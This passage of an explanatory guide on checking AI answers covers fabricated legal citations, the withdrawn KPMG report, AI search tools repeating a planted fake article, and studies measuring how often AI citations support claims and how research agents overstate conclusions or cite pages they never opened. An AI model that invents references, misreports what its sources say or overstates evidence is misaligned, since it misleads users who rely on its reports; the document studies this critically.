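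English courts make this comparison easy, because each judgment of the higher courts has a unique number. In *Rodney v Gee’z Micro Bar & Pitstop*, an appeal about the return of goods heard by the County Court at Dudley, a firm of solicitors cited *C v C* to support two points about civil procedure. Grimshaw (2026) found in the judgment that the number given for it belonged to a different case, about the disclosure of documents in family proceedings. The number given for *Grace v Black Horse Limited* led to a case that someone named Grace had brought against the Home Secretary.

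Another sign that nobody had looked closely was a note in a document the firm filed with the court. It said "Relevance: your client was a litigant in person", which reads like advice to a lawyer. The solicitor in charge said a paralegal had used electronic research tools to find and summarise cases, and accepted that the tools might have included AI. He had reviewed the summaries without verifying the cases or their numbers. Grimshaw concluded that "even the most simple of checks" would have exposed the errors, and called the failure inexcusable. According to Solicitor News, Grimshaw did not start contempt proceedings.

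Grimshaw relied on the High Court's ruling in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. The other side's solicitor raised the problem before the hearing, but the claimant's lawyers dismissed it as "cosmetic errors", according to *Fake it ‘til you… get referred to the SRA*, by the law firm Hausfeld. The barrister denied deliberately using AI for her research, though the law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that she accepted she might have unknowingly relied on AI-generated responses to her Google searches.

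Invented references can look precise. One of the fictitious cases in *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* (2025) was called *Qureshi v Qureshi* and had a year, a volume and a page number in a real series of law reports.

Researchers also publish invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 30 in 14 papers on computing education. At the field's SIGCSE conference, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that invented references are spread thinly across many scientific papers rather than concentrated in a few. A reader who confirms two or three references in a paper therefore can't assume that the others are real, and should check the one attached to the claim she cares about.

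### The KPMG report

In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on customer service and AI agents. The report gave 45 references for its examples of companies using AI. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, checked all 45 in *Chasing the Hallucinations*. It classed five as existing, 16 as hallucinations and 12 as unsure. The remaining 12 were too vague to match with any source.

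GPTZero defines hallucination broadly. It found a likely match for all 16 references in that group, but their titles were wrong, and usually their authors or dates were too. For example, the KPMG report credited a blog post about Transport for London to Transport for London itself. Three of the five "existing" references also had a wrong author or year. The analysis is therefore better evidence of garbled references than of nonexistent documents.

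GPTZero judged that 14 of the 33 references it could match did not support the report's text, which is a more serious problem than the garbling. The report cited one of them, a 2019 press release, as evidence that a Japanese railway company had AI agents recommending journeys and predicting disruption. Anyone who opened the press release could have seen that it doesn't mention AI.

GPTZero suspects that no human at KPMG checked the references, but it has no direct evidence of how the firm worked. KPMG told City AM that it had removed the report and was reviewing how it came to be published (*KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*). It also said that it expects staff to verify independent sources.

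The *Financial Times* contacted the organisations described in the report. According to International Accounting Bulletin, the bank UBS called the claims about its AI agents "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways said the claims about its agents were "not accurate". These replies are stronger evidence against the claims than a mismatched reference, because a company can use AI agents even if a press release doesn't mention them.

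### Reaching a current, primary source

The primary source depends on the claim. For a study's finding it is the paper, and for a lawsuit's outcome it is the judgment. For a claim about how UBS uses AI, it would be UBS's own records or staff. A company may want to exaggerate or play down what it does, so a reader who depends on such a claim should also look for a source with no stake in it.

An AI answer may link to a copy of the primary source, and the copy may lack later corrections. The Tow Center found that some AI tools linked to versions of news articles on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the publisher's site. To find the original, the reader can paste a distinctive sentence into an ordinary search engine. The Tow Center chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results, so this method would have worked on every article in its test, which the AI tools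 mostly failed.

To decide whether a source is current, the reader needs to know when it was last revised, what period it covers and what date her claim concerns. A recent document can contain old facts. GPTZero found that the KPMG report's user numbers for Doctolib, a medical booking company, seemed to come from 2022. A publisher may also have withdrawn or corrected a source since the AI system read it, as KPMG did. When much depends on the source, it is worth searching for its title with "withdrawn" or "correction".

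### Many pages with one origin

Agreement between several sources is reassuring only if the sources are independent. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation (getting websites to rank well in search results), describes a case where they weren't. In 2025 she asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, for news about her field. Its answer included a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" at Google, with two citations. Google had released no such update. Both citations were to AI-generated articles on marketing agencies' blogs, and the story had spread to several other websites.

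Ray's theory is that one AI-written article invents a detail, automated sites copy it, and AI search tools then treat the copies as confirmation. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because she didn't trace the articles back to the first one. She did show that AI search tools can repeat a false claim from a single article, without any copies. In January 2026 she published an invented article on her own blog about another Google update, saying Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, presented the update as real. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but noted that it didn't match Google's official communications.

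The KPMG report spread in a similar way. Its claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority appeared in the press, and chatbots cited the report. KPMG's own survey of chief executives, published the same month, put the figure for a similar question at 71%.

The reader can trace copies to their origin by opening each page and following any source it gives. Searching for an unusual phrase or number in quotation marks often finds more copies, since people and programs that copy a text tend to keep such details. Dates help to put the pages in order. A page's own date may be wrong or recent, but its earliest capture in the Wayback Machine shows that the page existed by then.

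When readers reach the last source in a chain of citations, they have to ask how its author could have known. A fact about a Google update could only have come from Google, so an agency blog that doesn't link to anything from Google gives no reason to believe the claim.

### Judging an unfamiliar site

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar site almost at once to find out what others have written about it, rather than judging it by its design or "About us" page, both of which the owner controls. The name comes from the row of browser tabs the reader opens along the way.

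In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew (2019) observed 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students evaluating websites. The historians and students often stayed on a page and trusted features such as its logo or web address. The fact-checkers quickly left the page to check other sources, and they reached better-founded conclusions in less time.

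Schools can teach the method. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) studied 499 high school students in one American school district. Students who took six 50-minute lessons improved more at judging online sources than similar students who did not. The researchers compared matched classes instead of assigning students at random. They tested the students at the end of the same semester, so how long the benefit lasts is less clear. The students practised on websites, not on AI answers.

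If a reader doing lateral reading searches for a site's name and sees an AI summary first, she should scroll past it to what other people have published, because the summary may draw on the same site she is trying to judge.

### Claims without a source, and searching for a refutation

When a claim has no citation, the reader can ask who would have had to record the fact if it were true, then search for that record directly. A law has a text, a drug trial usually has a registration, and a company merger has official filings. Asking the chatbot for a source after it has answered is quicker, but the chatbot may look only for a page that supports its answer.

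The reader's search terms can cause the same problem. Searching for "planning appeal six months" will find many pages containing those words, but does little to show whether her case is an exception. A neutral search such as "time limit to appeal refused house extension" can find evidence for either answer. She should then search for the opposite of the claim, for instance "planning appeal less than six months".

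Looking for a source that could refute the claim matters most when the claim is usually true, because supporting sources are easy to find even if it doesn't apply to the case at hand. It also helps with invented facts. Ray found that chatbots confidently described a September 2025 Google core update in detail when she asked about it by name, but further questions revealed that it had never happened. Starting with "Did Google release a core update in September 2025?" would have been more likely to reveal this.

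Failing to find a refutation is weak evidence for a claim. The evidence is stronger if the reader looked where a refutation would appear, such as in the current text of the law.

### What chatbots gain from better evidence

A reader might ask a chatbot to do the search. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested how well that works on political claims. They asked 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 to predict the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had given more than 6,000 statements on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight.

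Without outside evidence, ordinary models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering gained 0.06 on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and the model linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its replies. Google's search models scored slightly lower than the versions without search. One gave a link in 14 of roughly 6,000 replies, and another gave none.

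DeVerna and colleagues then supplied the models with summaries of the most relevant PolitiFact articles. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the best result rose from 0.27 to 0.90. The average improvement across models was 233%, which is large partly because the starting scores were low.

However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the models almost always received the summary for the claim they were checking, so they could do well by copying the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it. Their experiment can't separate the two, because it never gave the models the evidence without the verdict. It does show that a chatbot does much better when given the right document, but someone still has to find that document.

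### The source for the appeal deadline

The woman can find the source for the planning deadline herself. The time limit is a legal rule, so it must appear in a law, and the Planning Inspectorate must apply it. Her neutral search should lead her to the 12-week limit in the Inspectorate's *Procedural Guide*. This guide covers her case because she applied before its cutoff of 31 March.

She can then confirm the limit in the primary source, article 37 of the 2015 Order, on legislation.gov.uk. The site can show the original or an amended version of a law, so she needs to check that she is reading the one that applied to her refusal.

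She doesn't need an independent source for the length of the limit. The official pages all take it from the Order, so their agreement adds little, and no outside source could override the law. A disagreement would still be useful. If her letter gave six months, either the council made a mistake or she misread which kind of application she had made, and she should call the Inspectorate before doing anything else.

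The Order can't tell her when her 12 weeks began. For that, the primary source is the council's letter.

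## Comparing the claim with a single source

The woman has the *Procedural Guide* open and has written down the claim she needs to check, that an applicant in England has six months from the date on the decision letter to appeal against the refusal of a householder application. Next, she has to find the passage about her kind of case and compare its details with the claim.

Searching the page for "householder" finds the limit for her case, whatever the number is, while searching for "six months" leads to the rules for other applications. She should also read the heading above the passage, any notes below it and, in a table, the row and column labels, since these often determine which cases a number covers. If her search finds nothing, she should try other words, such as "house extension", before deciding that the page doesn't cover the subject.

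She can then go through the details one at a time:

| Detail | The claim | The guide | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Appeal against a refusal | Appeal against a refusal | Yes |
| Number and unit | Six months | 12 weeks | No |
| Starting date | Date on the decision letter | Date on the decision notice | Yes |
| Population (the cases covered) | Householder applications in England | Householder applications in England dated up to 31 March 2026 | Yes, for her |
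| Condition | None | An enforcement notice can change the limit | Only if she has received one |
| Strength | A fixed limit | A fixed limit | Yes |

Even a small mistake in any of these details can matter. Someone who reads "12 weeks" but remembers it as "three months" would count from 11 May to 11 August, eight days after the real deadline.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) gives examples from Google's search summaries. One summary described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but the cited pages described a flight that loops around the Moon without entering orbit. Another gave 10:30 p.m. as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars. One cited page mentioned 10:30, but for the 2025 ceremony.

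Differences in population and strength are easier to overlook, because the claim can look almost identical to the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI answers to clinical questions, describes three ways to overstate a source. An answer can apply advice for patients with diabetes to all patients, turn "may consider" into "should", or present an association as cause and effect.

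### Four verdicts

Zhang and colleagues sort the results of a comparison into four verdicts. A claim is fully supported if the evidence supports every point it makes, partly supported if the evidence supports only some, and not supported if the evidence supports none. It is contradicted if the evidence conflicts with at least one point.

The deadline claim could get any of these verdicts, depending on the source. The first and third sources below are imaginary.

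| Source | What it gives | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| An undated web page written in early 2003 | Six months for every refusal, including house extensions | Fully supported |
| The deadline section of Knowsley Council's page | Six months from the date on the notice, with no mention of householders | Partly supported |
| A page that covers only applications to build new houses | Six months for those applications | Not supported |
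| The *Procedural Guide* | 12 weeks for refused householder applications | Contradicted |

The claim is false in all four rows. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, therefore distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether the source is adequate for the reader's situation and plans. The 2003 page supports the claim but is not adequate for her situation and plans.

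The page about new houses gives a six-month limit, but the claim applies it to a type of application that the page doesn't cover. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, the claim counts as not supported, because it reuses the source's words for something else. A claim with the same mistake counts as contradicted when checked against the guide, because the guide covers both types of application.

A contradiction also overrides anything the source confirms. The guide and the claim give the same starting date, but recording the claim as "partly supported" would hide the only detail that matters to her. Under the rules, a checker who can't decide between two verdicts chooses the one less favorable to the claim.

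Partly supported claims often contain a detail that the evidence leaves out. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy. The quotation it gave supports the dose and the purpose but doesn't mention when to start. A reader who needs to know the timing should check it as a separate claim.

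Not all evaluators use these four verdicts. *MedCite* (2025), a study of citations in medical answers, uses full support, partial support and no support, so "no support" covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it never mentions. The difference matters to a reader because she can usually stop checking if a current official source contradicts a claim, but has to keep looking if the source doesn't mention it.

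### Working links to pages that lack the facts

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared claims with their cited pages on a large scale. They had 14 models act as research agents and write reports with citations. A program then split each report into sentences, matched them with their citations, fetched the cited pages and tested whether each link worked. A language model judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence that cited it and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

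These are the results for seven of the 11 frontier models, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
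| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All 11 had working links at least 94% of the time and relevant pages more than 80% of the time, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. Someone who opens a link, sees that the page is on the right topic and closes it would miss most of these failures.

The three open-source models often failed to produce a report with citations. One of them, Pixtral Large, produced a cited report for 16.7% of its questions.

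Onweller and colleagues give a total of 130 questions but don't state how many each model received. Judging by the success rates, it was probably 30. For example, 83.3% is 25 out of 30 and 96.7% is 29 out of 30, but no whole number out of 130 gives either percentage. Sixty would also fit, but only if all nine success rates below 100% came from even numbers of successes, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times. If each model received 30 questions, Pixtral Large's scores are based on five reports. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini is probably too large to be chance, but small differences in the table could easily be chance.

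In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues limited how many tool calls two of the models could make. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as a web search. The share of citations whose page supported the facts fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
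| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The scores for links and page relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues report an average drop of 42 percentage points. They attribute the drop to information overload, meaning that a model credits more facts to the wrong page when it has more sources to combine.

This is plausible, but GPT-5.4's decline isn't steady. The model lost about 53 of the 62 points in two drops, from 2 calls to 10 and from 100 to 150. The number of citations behind each percentage isn't reported and may be small. Claude Opus 4.6's results at ten calls could come from as few as 39 citations, in which case the 74.4% could easily be off by ten points.

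The two experiments are also hard to reconcile. Frontier models made 73 to 211 tool calls in the main comparison, where GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%. In the second experiment, GPT-5.4 scored that well only when limited to two calls. The questions or settings must have differed in a way that affects the scores.

### What could inflate the failures

Some of the failures may come from the scoring rather than the models. The model that judged relevance saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't mention a similar limit for judging facts, but in their outline of the program, both steps receive the same page text, so it isn't clear whether the fact judge saw whole pages. If it didn't, any fact that appeared only later in a long document would count as unsupported.

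The fact judge could only pass or fail a citation, and had to fail it if uncertain. A sentence with four correct details and one missing detail could therefore get the same score as one that was completely invented.

The way the program matched sentences with citations could add to the failures. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no citation of their own. Suppose the planning answer ended with a single link to a page about awards of costs. The program would test the deadline, the fee and the "yes" against that page, and all three would fail, even if the link was only meant for the last sentence.

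The program scored each cited page separately, so if a sentence took one fact from each of two pages, neither page would support the whole sentence and both citations could fail. Longer research probably produces more sentences like this, which might explain part of the decline with more tool calls.

One rule was less strict: the judge was supposed to pass facts that were "supported or consistent" with the page. A lenient judge could therefore pass a fact merely because nothing on the page conflicted with it. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. Without that agreement rate, readers can't reliably estimate how far the published rates are from the true ones.

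### Checking a quotation

When an answer links to a long page, the reader has to find the relevant passage. A word-for-word quotation makes this much quicker, because she can search the page for the quoted words and read the text around them. A program can also confirm that the words are there without judging what they mean.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well models supply such quotations. GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions based on 74 sections of four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each question, all 14 models received the same extracts from the guidelines and had to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short quotation after each claim. A program checked the wording of the quotations. A judge model then received the question, the claim and the quotation, but not the rest of the guideline, and gave one of the four verdicts. The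 setting was favourable, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because the questions came from the guidelines.

The percentages below are out of all the claims each model made. For the last column, the judge could also look for missing details elsewhere in the extracts.

| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Fully supported by the quotation or other text in the extracts |
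|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted the guidelines accurately every time, but its quotations fully supported only 244 of its 658 claims. For another 345, the quotation supported only part of the claim. The judge found the missing detail in the extracts for 316 of these, so the guideline supported the claim but the model had quoted too little of it. Counting these as supported brings the total to 560 claims, or 85.1%. That figure may be slightly too high, because a program confirmed that the extra passages were genuine but no second judge confirmed that they supported the claims.

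Of the 98 claims that remained, 54 overstated the quotation, usually by making a recommendation sound stronger. A longer quotation wouldn't fix these, because the error is in the claim.

The instructions probably contributed to the low score of 37.1%, because they asked the models for a short quotation while the judge required it to cover every point. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a quotation that supported every point, Claude Opus 5's score rose to 54.0%. Chance also contributed, since two repeat runs with the original instructions gave about 43%.

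Long sentences are harder to support with a short quotation, and more than half of Claude Opus 5's claims with genuine quotations had at least 35 words. The quotations fully supported 28% of these long claims, compared with 59% of claims under 25 words. But GPT-5.4 did better at every length, so sentence length explains only part of the difference between the two models.

### A poor quotation and a false claim

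A claim can be true even if the quotation offered for it is poor. Suppose the planning answer had correctly given 12 weeks for a refused householder application, but quoted only the words "within 12 weeks". The quotation doesn't show that the limit applies to householders, so the verdict would be "partly supported". But the same page would confirm the claim a line or two away. The right response is therefore to read more of the source before rejecting the claim.

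A genuine quotation can also make a false claim look proven. The guide's table does contain a six-month limit. If the answer quoted it without the row label, the woman could find the words in the guide and conclude that she had until November. She would have to read the label to see that the row was for other applications.

Quotations with an ellipsis need similar care. Zhang and colleagues' program accepted such a quotation if its pieces appeared in the section in the same order, however much text lay between them. The omitted text could include the condition that determines the answer in the reader's case.

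### Google's AI Overviews and medical answers

Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model split these into short claims and compared 98,020 of them with the pages each overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0%, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other on 1.4%. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

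The 11.0% depends on several choices. Xu and colleagues didn't read cited pages on social media and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages, especially weather forecasts, had also changed by the time the program fetched them. On the other hand, the study counted 4.4% of the claims, including the Oscars claim, as supported even though their support was only "vague", meaning less specific than the claim. Counting those claims as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4%.

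Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a much worse result for health questions. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI on realistic health conversations. The checker model HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the cited statements that it could check. HallOumi was stricter than the people who reviewed 100 of those statements, so Agnoli and colleagues corrected the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). One overview told the parent of a child who had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

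GPT-4.1 graded the overviews in that study for accuracy and completeness, using criteria written by doctors. An overview's grade was almost unrelated to the share of its statements that had support, with a correlation of 0.01. Overviews without any citations scored about as well as those with them. This may be because the model writes its answer first and finds citations afterwards, but Agnoli and colleagues couldn't test that explanation.

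In an earlier study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced SourceCheckup, which uses a language model to compare each statement in a medical answer with the sources the answer cites. They applied it to answers to 800 questions, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support. A preprint of this work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), reports that GPT-4, the model that judged the sources, agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether the tool's mistakes were mostly false alarms or unsupported statements that it missed. The models are also old by now.

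### Why these rates cannot be ranked

It would be easy to put these results in order and conclude that Google's overviews are far more reliable than research agents or medical chatbots. But the studies measured different things:

| Study | What it checked | What it compared that with | Rate of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Short claims in Google's overviews | All the pages the overview cited | 89% |
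| Wu and colleagues | Statements by GPT-4o with web search | The cited sources | About 70% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in Google's health overviews | The cited pages | 57% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentences in research reports | One cited page at a time | 39% to 77% (frontier models) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sentences in short clinical answers | The quotation alone | 13% to 78% |

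The support rate depends heavily on the size of the claim being checked. If 89% of single facts are supported, each independently of the others, a sentence containing three facts is fully supported only about 70% of the time (0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89). Checking whole sentences therefore gives a lower rate than checking single facts, even for the same text.

The studies also differ in how they treat claims without citations. Agnoli and colleagues left them out of their 57% and reported separately that such claims made up 20.8% of all statements. Zhang and colleagues counted them as failures. Onweller and colleagues tested many of them against the next citation in the report.

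In Xu and colleagues' health category, 94.8% of the claims in Google's overviews had support, compared with 57% in Agnoli and colleagues' study of the same product a few months later. Agnoli and colleagues point out that Xu and colleagues' questions were much simpler and that a different model judged the claims. The health category also had only 74 overviews. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that Google's overviews got worse between April and September.

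The rule for partial support can matter even more than the questions. Of Claude Opus 5's claims with a genuine quotation, 99.7% are supported if partial support counts and 37.8% if it doesn't. Both figures come from the same answers, quotations and judge.

Comparing models within one study is safer because they all face the same questions and rules, but the ranking can still depend on what the study measures. GPT-5.4 scored twice as high as Claude Opus 5 when only the quotation counted, but less than eight points higher when the judge could read the rest of the extracts.

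## Checking a conclusion drawn from many sources

The most consequential claim in a long AI report is often a conclusion that appears in no single source. A research agent reads many documents, cites them for individual facts, and then draws a conclusion from those facts combined. That conclusion can be wrong even if every citation supports the sentence it is attached to.

Suppose the woman had asked a research agent in June, when she could still appeal, whether to appeal or to send the council a smaller design. The agent's report, which is also made up, ends like this:

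> An appeal is free, and you can apply for an award of costs if the council has behaved unreasonably. Appealing is therefore the best way to get your extension, and it carries no financial risk.

The official guidance supports both facts in the opening sentence, but not the advice that follows. She can find this out in four steps:

1. Write out the premises, meaning the facts that the conclusion needs, including any that the report leaves out.
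2. Check the weakest premise.
3. Ask whether the premises, if they were all true, would establish the conclusion.
4. Search the same sources for anything that limits the conclusion.

The word "best" is justified only if a smaller design would serve her worse, which the report doesn't state. This premise is the weakest because the report gives no evidence for it and the *Procedural Guide* sometimes recommends a new design instead.

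She can test "no financial risk" by imagining a case where the premises are true but the conclusion is false. For example, the appeal is free, but she pays a planning consultant and gets nothing back because the council has behaved reasonably. According to the guide, everyone normally pays their own expenses. Both limits on what she can recover are in a document that the agent could have cited for the rules on costs.

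If a conclusion needs every one of its premises, one false premise removes its support. But when the premises are separate reasons for the conclusion, such as five trials that each found a drug to work, losing one only weakens the support.

Automated checkers need rules for this too. *CompareDR* (2026), a method for comparing research reports, lets its checker model combine evidence from several sources but not fill in a missing premise. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) also asks whether an agent considered other interpretations of its evidence. The woman's facts fit a different plan equally well. She could try the smaller design first, and appeal before the 12 weeks run out if the council hasn't approved it.

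### How SmoothScore works

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this failure "smoothing". A smoothed conclusion has some support in evidence drawn from several places, but is stronger or broader than all the cited evidence together warrants.

In one of their examples, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, compared two ways of building AI models that handle both images and text. One way is to turn an image into a sequence of small units called tokens, much like the words in a sentence. The other is diffusion, which gradually turns random noise into a picture. Luna concluded that image tokens looked "more promising" for a general-purpose model. A paper it cited reports that people preferred the results of a token model called Emu3 to those of the diffusion model SDXL. But Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automated test in the same paper,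 and other studies found that diffusion or hybrid models used computing power more efficiently.

SmoothScore, the measure that Singha Roy and colleagues built, looks for such cases in four stages:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with their hedges and conditions.
2. For each conclusion, one agent goes through the full text of every document cited in the report and gathers evidence for it. Another agent goes through the same documents and gathers evidence that contradicts or limits it.
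3. A model groups the evidence by aspect, such as cost or picture quality, regardless of which side it favours.
4. A judge model compares the conclusion with the grouped evidence and gives it a score from 1 to 5.

The score depends on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence:

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat and leave the conclusion as it is |
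| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope or certainty, but keep the general direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Singha Roy and colleagues call a conclusion materially smoothed if it scores 3 or more, and severely smoothed if it scores 4 or 5. The advice to appeal would probably get a 4, because a faithful version would have to recommend a smaller design in some cases.

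The judge considers more than the amount of evidence on each side. One report forecast that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, would become "a mainstream component" of training for reasoning models. The agents found 61 pieces of evidence for this and 77 against. The conclusion still scored 2, because most of the objections showed that the method has limits or rivals, which don't prevent it from becoming mainstream.

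### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues gave seven systems up to 125 research questions from four existing sets, more than half of them about AI research. They scored about 5,700 conclusions. Each range below runs from a system's lowest result on any question set to its highest.

| System | Average score | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
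| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 2.49–2.70 | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 22–35% |

The GPT and Claude models used web search, while DR Tulu and QUEST are open research agents. Even in the best case, more than a fifth of the conclusions needed an important change. Very few needed replacing, so most smoothed conclusions contained something true that the agent had overstated.

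Gemini's reports cited 31 to 49 documents on average, compared with 9 to 20 for Luna and Sol. More documents give the second agent more places to find a limit, so Gemini's scores could partly reflect how much it cites. The evidence is mixed. Among reports by the same system, the number of documents cited was almost uncorrelated with smoothing overall (0.03), but for Sol the correlation was 0.27.

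Questions that ask which of two options is better seemed to produce more smoothing, perhaps because they push the agent to pick a winner and drop the qualifications. So did requests for an overview of a whole topic. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed this in examples but didn't measure it. The woman asked whether to appeal or redesign, which is a question of the first kind. She might get a more careful report if she asked when each option makes sense.

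### Three common patterns

Singha Roy and colleagues use the term "unsupported composition" for cases where an agent joins separate findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested. One report named three techniques for making AI models run faster and concluded that using them together "ensures" that very large models can avoid a steep rise in response time. This conclusion scored 3. Each technique saves time in some settings, but none of the evidence covered all three at once, and each adds work of its own that could cancel some of the savings.

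Scope expansion means presenting a result from particular conditions as a general rule. A report on vision transformers, which are models that analyse images, claimed that they need far fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and are less prone to overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). Some of these models did well with less computing power in certain comparisons. But they often have as many parameters as other models or more, and they can overfit more when training data is scarce. The score was 4.

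Premature closure means presenting an open problem as solved. One report covered a method that lets institutions such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. According to the report, the method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between institutions' data "while strictly preserving" privacy. This conclusion scored 5. The evidence showed that the method reduces both problems, but that performance still falls as the data becomes more varied and attacks on privacy remain possible.

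*DeepFact* (2026) describes similar errors, such as applying a global trend to a particular region without evidence from that region. In its test set of claims from research reports, 27.0% of the claims that the researchers had not deliberately altered lacked support.

### How far to trust the scores

Two of the three researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. The judge, GPT-5, agreed with one of them almost as often, giving the same score 56% of the time and coming within one point 93% of the time.

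The judge and the researcher agreed less on whether a conclusion was materially smoothed at all. The researcher gave a score of 3 or more to 62% of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or more. Nearly four in ten of the judge's flags were therefore questionable, so the percentages in the table are only rough estimates.

The judge's scores also differed more between systems than the researcher's did. On the 73 conclusions, Gemini's average was 0.75 points above Luna's in the researcher's scores and 1.33 points above in GPT-5's. Judges from Google and Anthropic put the gap at about 1.5 points, which suggests that GPT-5's wider gap did not come from favouring another OpenAI model. Those two judges gave much higher scores throughout, and matched the researcher exactly on only 27% and 19% of conclusions, respectively. All three judges ranked Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini in the same order as the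 researcher. The sample contained no conclusions from the other four systems.

SmoothScore also treats the cited documents as the only evidence, so an agent that cites only favourable studies can get a perfect score for a one-sided conclusion.

### Cited pages that the agents never opened

Agents can miss the limits stated in a document because they never open it. On the largest question set, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none. It worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters (about 100 words). Sol opened 28% of its cited pages, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and DR Tulu each opened 1% or less.

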